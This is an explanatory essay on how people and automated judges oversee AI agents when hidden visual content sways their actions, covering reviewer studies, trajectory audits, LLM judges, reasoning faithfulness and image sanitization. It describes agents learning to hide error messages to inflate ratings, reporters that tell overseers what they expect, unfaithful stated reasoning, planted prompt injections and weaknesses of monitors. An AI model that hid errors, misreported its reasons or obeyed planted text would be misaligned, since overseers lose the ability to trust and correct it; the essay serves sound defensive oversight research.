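In an invented example, two agents have to buy the cheaper of two similar cables on each page of a shop. One reads the prices but sometimes misreads them, so raters approve 93 percent of its purchases. The other follows an imperceptible mark, a slight difference in compression that the shop's software leaves on some product pictures. The mark is on the cheaper cable's picture on 95 percent of the training pages, so raters approve 95 percent of this agent's purchases.

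Over 1,000 pages, the price reader earns 930 approvals and the mark follower 950. Asking raters to compare the agents directly also favours the mark follower. If the agents' mistakes are independent, only the mark follower is right on about 67 pages, and only the price reader is right on about 47. Both methods favour the mark follower even if the raters check every price and never make a mistake.

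Then the shop changes its image software, and the mark lands on either cable at random. The price reader still succeeds 93 percent of the time, but the mark follower drops to 50 percent. If the new software instead puts the mark on the more expensive cable 95 percent of the time, the mark follower succeeds on only 5 percent of pages.

Even a partial change can reverse the ranking. Let q be the share of pages where the old match still holds, with the mark placed at random on the rest. The mark follower's success rate is then

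0.95q + 0.5(1 − q)

This falls below 0.93 when q is less than about 0.956, so the price reader becomes the better agent once the mark is random on about one page in 22. A real agent might combine both clues, which would make its dependence on the mark harder to notice.

### When raters misjudge what happened

The raters in this example judge every purchase correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when raters see too little to judge the outcome. For instance, a rater might see only the last screen of a batch of actions, or a log that leaves out error messages.

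Let s be everything that happened during a task and G(s) its true value to the rater, which the researchers call the return. The rater sees only an observation o and forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that each possible sequence of events s′ took place. The return that the rater infers is an average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Under the model's assumptions, raters comparing two runs are more likely to prefer the one whose return they infer to be higher. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF therefore trains the agent to maximise G_obs, which measures how good its work looks, instead of the true return, G.

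One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Here it is with invented numbers. A successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −4, and not trying at all 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The true average returns are

Errors left visible: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2

Errors hidden: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5

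After a failure with a hidden error, the rater sees an empty log. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid an error and a 90 percent chance that it never tried. The inferred return for that log is 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.4, so the average inferred return from hiding errors is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 2.3

This is higher than the 2 for leaving errors visible, so training favours hiding them. With these numbers, training would favour leaving errors visible only if the rater put the chance of a hidden error above 25 percent.

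Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour makes raters overestimate its work more than they would if it behaved in the best way, so they infer a higher return. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

They call the other failure overjustification: the agent makes raters underestimate it less, but its work gets worse. In their example, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a suspicious rater may assume the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. A shopping agent might similarly open page after page just to show that it had compared prices.

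The researchers prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training produces behaviour that looks best to raters but isn't. This behaviour has a higher inferred return and a lower true return than the truly best behaviour, so the average gap between the two returns, G_obs − G, is larger. That gap equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that the truly best behaviour doesn't also look best to raters.

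Neither failure occurs in the cable example if raters check the prices, because the inferred and true returns are equal on every training page. The ratings are accurate but contain too little information about what the agent will do on other pages. If raters instead trust the agent's account of the prices, they may also approve the 5 percent of purchases that are wrong, and then Lang and colleagues' analysis applies.

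Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues built a version of RLHF that takes the rater's belief into account, and in small simulations it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires developers to know what raters believe, and even that may not be enough, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Developers therefore can't learn from any number of ratings how differently the rater would value the two.

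### Asking the agent for its reason

Raters could ask the agent why it chose a cable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines why people might not be able to trust such an answer. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show if people carry out a plan. Some plans involve tampering with a camera so that everything looks fine. The model may have information about the tampering that the picture doesn't show, and the problem is how to get the model to report it honestly.

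One approach is to train a reporter, a system that answers questions using the model's internal information. People supply the correct answers for cases they understand. But two kinds of reporter could do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the model's information implies, while a human simulator reports what it predicts a person would conclude from the picture. They agree when the person is right and differ when the picture misleads the person, which is when people most need the direct translator.

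The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals for catching a human simulator. One proposal is to check whether the reporter's internal numbers help another model predict what people will do, since a human simulator has to work out what people think. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the wider problem as unsolved.

The same difficulty arises with the cables if raters also grade the agents' explanations. When the mark follower buys the cheaper cable and writes "I chose it because it was cheaper", the raters check the prices and mark the explanation correct. If it wrote instead that the picture had unusual compression, they would probably mark it wrong. Training on these grades would teach the mark follower to give the price reader's explanation.

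Ramos and colleagues could recover compression levels from an encoder because they had compressed the photos themselves and knew the correct answers. A rater who has never suspected compression doesn't have those answers to train a reporter on.

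## How well do people review agents when the evidence is visible?

Review is hardest when people can't see what caused a mistake. Researchers have mostly studied an easier case, in which everything a reviewer needs to spot a mistake is on the screen or a click away. People still miss many of these mistakes, often while feeling sure of themselves.

### Catching mistakes in an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could take over from the agent at any point. Participant and agent together failed to reach a correct result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a cart, five of ten attempts to list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

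In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. These results depend on both the agent's ability and the reviewer's, and the researchers chose tasks that sometimes made the agent fail.

The third study measures review more cleanly. Twelve new participants each looked at eight finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used a copy of Magentic-UI's existing display for four of the tasks and a redesigned display for the other four. The redesign added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant screenshots and text. The counts in this table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

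| | Existing display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

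The researchers express such differences as Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two averages with the usual spread of individual scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average with the redesigned display, M₂ is the average with the existing one, and s is the standard deviation. J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the redesign. Dividing by a standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and the correction reduces that to 0.85.

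Participants found errors faster with the redesign (g = −0.65), but their accuracy improved only slightly (g = 0.18). As the table shows, this gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. They caught no additional errors. Their confidence also became less informative. With the existing display, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, but with the redesign they were about equally sure of both.

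The study had only twelve participants, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence intervals (ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well) include no effect for both the time to find an error (−1.54 to 0.12) and accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94). The interval for confidence in missed errors (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes no effect. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so ordinary reviewers may miss more errors.

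Programmers show a similar mixture of confidence and missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who used an agent to write short Python functions. Participants could read every line of the evidence, which was code rather than screenshots. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

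Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified faulty code when a check failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The share of silent defects they fixed ranged from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

### Does watching the agent help?

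A person who supervises an agent can stop it before it does any damage. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on 16 websites they built, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an early OpenAI agent, and could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

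When people supervised the agent, the rate at which they avoided the designs rose in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed at 100 percent in four and fell in two. The researchers nevertheless write that people were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 tasks. The rise was largest for the ticked box, where 33 percent of people avoided the design alone and 80 percent did while supervising. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so one person's choice can change it by about nine points.

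It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided the trap on eleven sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five, where a person's judgement mattered most, participants who supervised the agent avoided the trap 25 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the site. The lowest figure was for a site that misled visitors into thinking they had to register. Participants did worse on that site when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone, though the difference amounts to one or two people.

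Participants avoided more traps when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported seeing nothing manipulative after 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. They often stopped the agent simply because it did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The method more clearly affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people did not improve as much at intervening in those that remained. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that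 a risky moment needed their judgement, which is one argument for approval prompts built from the true action.

Some evidence is in plain view but in a place where few people look. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, built 234 pages by adding each of six kinds of trap to 39 tasks from real websites, such as booking a flight. They tested six agents on every page. One trap was a pop-up privacy policy that contained planted instructions and a false justification for collecting sensitive data. It succeeded against Operator in 18 percent of tasks and against an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 74 percent.

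The researchers also recruited 39 people, who did six tasks each. Thirty-eight of the people accepted the planted policy, and 35 went on to enter sensitive information that the task didn't call for. They were doing the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent, and they used made-up identities, which may have made them less careful. But a supervisor who treats a privacy policy the same way would miss the instruction that misled the agent, even though it is in ordinary text on the screen.

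The study is less clear about whether people handle other traps better than agents do. When a paid subscription was on by default, agents left it on in 74 to 100 percent of tasks. The paper gives conflicting figures for people, 77 percent in a table and 36 percent in the text.

### Why reviewers overlook what they could see

Supervisors have to divide their attention. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one panel showed participants the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions on the page. Eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one assumed that the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

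Several participants also looked only at the product the agent selected, or only at the tab it had open. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." In the cable example, a reviewer who looks only at the chosen cable sees a good rating and a price under $15. The reviewer misses an equally good cable that costs 50 cents less, because it is on a part of the page where the agent did nothing.

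Someone who reviews the work afterwards has more time but may have a long record to read. In the first Magentic-UI study, nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans could be wordy, repetitive or hard to understand. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the step that went wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary in their second study. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first. Participants correctly judged wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list also took the longest to use, at about nine minutes when the answer was wrong. Each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the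 difference.

The flowchart's poor result fits the explanations participants gave for their mistakes. Those who accepted a wrong answer most often said the agent's process seemed reasonable because it had visited a suitable website, searched for the right things and followed a logical plan. The flowchart drew attention to the plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly. Other participants trusted an answer because it came with evidence, without opening all the screenshots.

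The redesigned display in the third study may have encouraged the same mistake. It showed a green tick beside each requirement listed as complete in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them and found that they set limits for agents in advance, planned tasks with the agents, monitored them and reviewed their work afterwards. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, some of these developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

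Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing agents makes people worse at reviewing them. A user who has to approve one step after another may stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on when they have to intervene. Their position paper reviews other research and contains no new experiment. If they are right, though, more capable agents could leave reviewers less prepared, because a reviewer who seldom finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

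Active checking doesn't guarantee that people catch an error either. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants through 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 40, they checked something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 the check produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

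Most failures occurred because participants chose a check that didn't reveal the error. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again did not expose the error. A participant who entered a $20 charge and a $20 refund would have seen a balance of $20 instead of zero. In five tasks, participants saw revealing evidence like this but didn't realise what it meant.

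The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses. Overall, people's eyes rested on fewer points per minute in the tasks where they fixed the defect, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed another. Time was a better clue, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. A log of where a reviewer looked therefore can't establish that the reviewer understood what was there.

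### What carries over to invisible causes

People can get better at finding evidence that they would otherwise overlook. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three programming tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. They checked about as often as before, but chose better checks and interpreted the results better. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people.

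The extra vigilance people show after an obvious failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat the drop as suggestive.

None of this helps if the reviewer cannot perceive the evidence at all. Suppose an agent chooses the same cable on two occasions, once because of imperceptible text and once for an ordinary reason, and the two records look identical to the reviewer. With nothing else to go on, the reviewer is equally likely to approve either order:

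P(approve | hidden text) = P(approve | no hidden text)

Training can raise or lower the refusal rates for influenced and untampered orders together, but it can't make the two rates differ. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 orders that all look fine, and hidden text influenced 10 of them. A relaxed reviewer who refuses 2 percent of orders refuses 20, including on average 0.2 of the influenced ones. After a stern warning about hidden text, the reviewer refuses 20 percent, or 200 orders. On average, 2 of those were influenced and 198 were not.

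The equation doesn't apply when the hidden cause leads to a visibly wrong action, such as buying headphones instead of a cable. The reviewer then has a visible error to find, so the studies of visible evidence are relevant. They suggest that reviewers will catch some of these actions and miss others. They can't provide a reliable catch rate, because each study had between 12 and 48 participants, and the tasks and agents differed.

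Trusting an agent because its process seems reasonable is a bigger problem when the cause of its choice is invisible. In the Magentic-UI studies, the process looked reasonable but contained a mistake that a diligent reviewer could find. When hidden text only leads an agent to choose one suitable cable over another, there may be no such mistake.

Researchers who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory describe a similar requirement in a summary published by the Social Science Research Council. They conclude that people can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small problem becomes a serious one. A reviewer may know the agent well and have a working stop button, but lacks visibility if the screenshot contains text that people can't see.

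No published study appears to have tested reviewers on an agent's record in which an imperceptible feature caused the action. *SteeringFrames* (2026) comes closest to testing what people notice. The researchers designed picture frames that steer a model's answers when placed around a photo, and asked 15 volunteers 20 questions each about how suspicious the images looked. The researchers couldn't rule out that a frame designed to steer the model looks slightly more suspicious than the same frame without the steering pattern. The volunteers judged still images, with no task or action to review, and knew they were looking for something suspicious.

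A direct test would give reviewers pairs of records in which the agent did the same thing but only one record contained the hidden feature, and compare how often they refused each kind. If people can't perceive the feature, the two refusal rates should be equal, though the experiment with the altered vase photos suggests they might differ slightly.

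## What can a trajectory audit find when the cause cannot be seen?

When reviewers can't see what caused an action, they can still examine the action itself. In a trajectory audit, people or software check the recorded trajectory for wrong or unexplained actions. They compare each action with the user's instruction, the agent's previous plan and the visible screen, and mark any step that none of these explains.

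*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines aligned actions in a way an auditor can apply. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction rather than some other directive, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a contribution to the task. It doesn't have to be efficient or successful. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu while looking for a price filter is still trying to do what the user asked.

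An auditor can often judge an action's consequences and relevance from the record. Whether the action served the user or a hidden instruction depends on what caused it, and if the cause is invisible, the auditor has to infer it from what the action did.

### A hijacked click and a plausible choice

Suppose the agent is again shopping for a well-reviewed USB-C cable under $15, and hidden text on the results page hijacks one of its clicks.

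| Step | Action | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the shop for "USB-C cable" | The instruction |
| 2 | Sets the price filter to under $15 | The instruction |
| 3 | Scrolls down and writes that it will open the $11.99 cable | The cable's price and 4.6 stars |
| 4 | Clicks "Add" beside a delivery plan for $9 a month | Nothing visible |
| 5 | Opens the $11.99 cable and adds it to the cart | The plan in step 3 |
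| 6 | Opens the checkout and asks the user to approve the order | The instruction |

The auditor marks step 4 because the user never asked for a delivery plan, the agent had just written that it would open a cable, and nothing on the screen shows that buyers need the plan.

This doesn't show that hidden text was responsible. The agent may have made a grounding error, meaning it was wrong about which screen element was at the spot it clicked, or the page may have moved after the agent took its screenshot. If the "Add" button is right next to the cable's link, an ordinary miss is quite likely. The user can cancel the delivery plan in any case.

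In the earlier example, hidden text leads the agent to choose the $12.49 cable over an equally suitable one. In step 3 the agent writes that it will open that cable's page because of its braided cord, and in steps 4 to 6 it opens the page, adds the cable to the cart and asks for approval. The auditor finds nothing to mark because each step follows from the one before.

### Comparing many trajectories

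A bias that leaves no trace in one order can show up in a large number of them. Suppose an agent chooses between the same two cables again and again, and would normally pick each one half the time. In n independent orders, the share that goes to one cable varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. If hidden text shifts that share by d, the shift equals three standard deviations when

n = (3 × 0.5 / d)² = (1.5 / d)²

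An auditor needs about 25 orders to see a shift from 50 to 80 percent this clearly, but about 900 to see a shift from 50 to 55 percent. Each of those 900 orders could look reasonable.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used this approach to find biases with visible causes. They showed agents a page of eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then fitted a model that gives each product a score U, so that the chance of the agent choosing product j is

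P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and being in the second column added 0.557 compared with the fourth. These estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, the agent would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time and the second one in the top row about 27 percent of the time. Over 200 purchases, it would choose the latter about 54 times, compared with 25 if it had no position bias. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

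Random placement was essential to this result. In an ordinary shop's records, the top row may sell more because the shop puts its best products there. The researchers also knew where each product was, so they could compare positions. An auditor who can't see a pattern can't sort trajectories by whether they contain it, but can group them by product, seller or date and look for choices that price, rating and position don't explain. An excess of such choices is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of tampering.

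Matched pairs can reveal smaller effects. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested language models on written job, loan and university applications. One model suggested features that might matter, and software produced two versions of each application that differed in a single feature. The researchers then counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If b applications succeed only with the feature and c succeed only without it, the test statistic is

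(b − c)² / (b + c)

In one example, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. As an illustration with invented counts, this gap would appear if 221 applications were approved only with the sentence (b) and 129 only without it (c), giving a test statistic of about 24. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The researchers report a similar probability for their real data.

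This method can find only biases that a person or a model has proposed for testing. A program that lists plausible influences on a cable purchase might include price, brand and position, but it would be unlikely to include a slight change to the pixels in the fourth picture.

### Automated judges

People can't closely read thousands of trajectories, so researchers use language models as judges. A judge receives all or part of a trajectory and answers questions about it, such as whether the agent finished the task or did something the user didn't want. Researchers score the judge by comparing its answers with those of people who reviewed the same trajectories.

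Shayegani, Hines and colleagues explain in *Just Do It!?* (2026) that OS-Harm, a 2025 safety test for agents that operate computers, uses judges because fixed rules can't cover everything an agent might do. They also used judges in BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks in which a careful agent would notice a problem, such as being asked to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested 12 judges on more ordinary web tasks. Ning and colleagues built DeAction, which checks each action before the agent carries it out.

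| Test | What the judge receives | What people labelled | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | The agent's reasoning and actions, usually with the final screenshot or accessibility tree | 1,302 trajectories | 69.8% of "success" verdicts correct |
| BLIND-ACT | The instruction, a hint about the problem, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the accessibility tree at each step | 48 trajectories | 93.75% agreement with people |
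| DeAction | The instruction, a summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action | 2,264 steps | 89.9% of alarms correct, 76.8% of misaligned steps caught |

The unwanted delivery plan would count as a side effect in AgentRewardBench. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7 percent of the time. Judges also tended to accept the agent's account. In one case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge marked the task as a success.

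Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025. DeAction did better with the newer GPT-5.1 Thinking, but its test contained almost as many misaligned steps as aligned ones. Going by its published scores, it raised false alarms on about 6.8 percent of aligned steps. If only 1 step in 100 were misaligned in everyday use, then over 10,000 steps DeAction would catch about 77 of the 100 misaligned steps and raise about 676 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

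DeAction was best at catching agents that followed planted instructions, because the signs were explicit. These cases came from tests that place instructions in web pages, pop-ups and other parts of the screen. DeAction sometimes missed cases where the instructions were better disguised, so its results may not apply to instructions that people can't see.

*RiOSWorld*, by Yang, Shao and colleagues, combines a judge with fixed rules. The judge reads the agent's thoughts and actions to decide whether it intended something risky, and the rules check whether the risky event happened, such as a harmful file reaching a certain folder. In tests with fraudulent requests for account details, the judge found a risky intention in an average of 84.9 percent of runs, but the rules found a completed risk in 20.5 percent. A rule that checks the computer's final state works whether or not anyone can see why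 the agent acted. But somebody has to define the bad outcome in advance, and buying an acceptable cable wouldn't count as one.

### When people and judges miss the same thing

In BLIND-ACT, the judge agreed with the human majority on 45 of 48 trajectories (93.75 percent), all from an agent running GPT-4.1. The published scores imply that the majority found blind pursuit of a goal in 30 of the 48, so a judge that always gave that verdict would have agreed with the majority 62.5 percent of the time.

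The judge also received a hint for each task about what might go wrong, and nobody could write such a hint for a hidden cause they didn't suspect. A version of the judge that received the agent's reasoning and actions, but nothing from the screen, had the same 93.75 percent agreement on the agent's intentions, so that figure is poor evidence that the judge can find a cause in an image. Information from the screen did raise agreement on whether the agent had carried out the unwanted action, from 85.42 to 93.75 percent.

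Agreement with people is especially misleading when people miss the cause too. Suppose hidden text influenced 10 of 100 cable orders, but every order looks fine and human reviewers approve them all. A judge that also approves all 100 agrees with the reviewers perfectly but catches none of the influenced orders. If another judge correctly flags the 10, it agrees with them only 90 percent of the time, and its correct flags count as mistakes. To score judges fairly in these cases, researchers need labels based on what they planted in each screenshot as well as on what reviewers noticed.

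A model judge that reads the agent's screenshots may respond to the same hidden content. Using a different model from the agent's could help against small pixel changes, because patterns tuned to one model often fail on another. It would help less against faint text, which many models can read. The judge might usefully report the text, or it might follow instructions in it. A judge that reads only the agent's reasoning and actions avoids this problem but depends on the agent's description of what happened.

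### Does the stated reasoning name the visual cause?

The agent's stated reasoning could help an auditor if it mentioned the feature that influenced the action. Researchers have tested whether stated reasoning mentions such features, using visible cues whose presence they control.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked vision-language models about the colours of shapes in images, adding marks that endorsed a wrong answer. They gave each model only questions it had answered correctly without the marks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the marks in 44 of 50 cases and didn't mention them in 40 of those. The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed them in only 8 of 48 cases and didn't mention them in 2 of those.

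The researchers then added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong answer as the marks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave that answer in 49 of 50 cases and mentioned neither cue in only 6. Its explanations seemed more open, but 35 of the 49 mentioned only the written hint. An auditor who finds one influence in an agent's reasoning therefore can't assume it was the only one.

Asking the model to disclose more didn't correct its answers. In 40 cases with both cues, the researchers asked the same model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues. Wrong answers that mentioned neither cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times.

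Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also found that models mention visual influences less often than written ones. They asked models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera, and tried to bias the answer with hints or with changes such as a thicker box around one object. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the biases most often, while the other models almost never did.

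Sometimes a model reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating such reversals as a warning sign. The first shopping example has a similar mismatch, because the agent writes that it will open a cable but then clicks on a delivery plan. When the agent chooses between two cables, it gives a plausible reason and acts on it, so there is no such mismatch.

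A further test measures whether explanations mention the things that matter most to an answer. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers removed one object from each of several thousand pictures. They measured how far this shifted a model's answer probabilities, using

½ × Σ |p_k − p′_k|

where p_k is the probability of answer k with the original picture and p′_k is its probability with the edited one. If a model's probabilities for two answers changed from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the shift would be 0.3.

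The researchers then checked whether explanations were more likely to mention the object when the shift was larger. They measured this as a correlation, where zero means no relationship. Across eight models, the correlation averaged 0.20 on one set of pictures and 0.13 on another when the model reasoned before answering, as agents usually do before acting. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, the averages were higher, at 0.30 and 0.26. The editing software made some mistakes, but in a manual check, the edits and their descriptions were correct in 87.9 percent of the examples reviewed.

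A correct result doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that models can reach the right answer through reasoning steps that don't match the image. Showing part of the image as evidence may not confirm the explanation either. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models whose reasoning combines text with visual material, and found that their answers barely changed when the visual material was altered but changed substantially when the text was.

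In all the image experiments described here, people could see the cue or the missing object, so a careful reader had a chance of noticing what an explanation left out. When the visual cause is invisible to people, the reader doesn't know that the explanation has left anything out.

An agent's stated reasoning can still give the auditor something to investigate. If the agent writes that "the page recommends the $12.49 cable" and the auditor can't find any recommendation, the agent may have invented it, or it may have read text that the auditor can't see.

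### What to store for an investigation

An auditor may not suspect a hidden cause until weeks after an order, when a pattern appears across many trajectories. By then the web page may have changed, so the developer needs to have stored enough data to reconstruct the step.

| What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model-side image, with no further compression | Compressing the image again could change or remove the feature that influenced the agent |
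| The preprocessing settings, including size, resizing method, compression and any added labels | They help show whether the agent's software created a pattern that wasn't in the original screenshot |
| The page structure, meaning the DOM and accessibility tree | It may contain text or elements that a person can't see in the screenshot |
| The exact model version | A different version may respond differently to the same screen |
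| The sampling settings | They control how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words and actions |

The developer also needs to store the instructions and history the model received at that step. Without them, an investigator who repeats the step can't tell whether a different result comes from the image or from missing text.

Page structure is useful to reviewers even when the model works from pixels. Each observation in AgentRewardBench includes a screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree, and the experts could consult the accessibility tree when a screenshot wasn't enough. Reviewers can't explain everything from page structure, because small changes to a product photo's pixels may leave the page's text and layout untouched.

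Exact images are small enough to save in practice. An uncompressed image of 1456 by 819 pixels, with three one-byte colour values per pixel, takes up about 3.6 megabytes, and six take up about 21 megabytes. A lossless format such as PNG can reduce this without changing any pixel.

Even with all this information, a single repeat may give a different result. Yang and colleagues ran their risky tasks several times because the same task didn't always trigger the risk. Suppose hidden text makes an agent choose the more expensive cable 70 percent of the time. An investigator who repeats the step once has a 30 percent chance of seeing the agent choose the other cable. An investigator who sees that might wrongly conclude that the text had no effect.

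A change of model can make an audit even more confusing. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. An auditor who used the official release to investigate a purchase made by the preview version could find the opposite bias. If the auditor combined purchases from both versions, the two biases could partly cancel out and make the agent appear less biased than either version was.

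## Do image transforms remove hidden content or reveal it to reviewers?

Input sanitization alters a screenshot before the model reads it, to destroy hidden content. Software can also alter a copy of the screenshot to make hidden content visible to the reviewer. Both use the same kinds of operation, such as changing the contrast or reducing the number of colours, and an operation meant to destroy hidden content sometimes makes it clearer.

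### Rounding and stretching

Suppose software reduces a greyscale image from 256 levels to 16 (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255) by rounding each pixel to the nearest one. Faint text at 250 on a white page at 255 disappears, because both values round to 255.

Now suppose the text is at 125 on a grey panel at 128. The nearest levels are 119 and 136, with a midpoint of 127.5, so the text rounds down to 119 and the panel rounds up to 136. The difference between them grows from 3 to 17, and the contrast ratio rises from about 1.04 to 1.26, which makes the text easier for both the model and a person to read.

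Contrast stretching takes a narrow range of values and spreads it over the whole scale:

new value = 255 × (old value − low) / (high − low)

Anything below the range becomes 0 and anything above it becomes 255. The result depends on the range:

| | Original | Rounded to 16 levels | Stretched from 120–135 | Stretched from 240–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text on white | 250 on 255 | 255 on 255 | 255 on 255 | 170 on 255 |
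| Faint text on grey | 125 on 128 | 119 on 136 | 85 on 136 | 0 on 0 |

Each contrast stretch reveals one text and erases the other, so a reviewer has to try several ranges. Stretching a whole screenshot automatically usually does nothing, because most pages already contain black text and a white background and so span the full brightness range. Stretching small regions separately works better.

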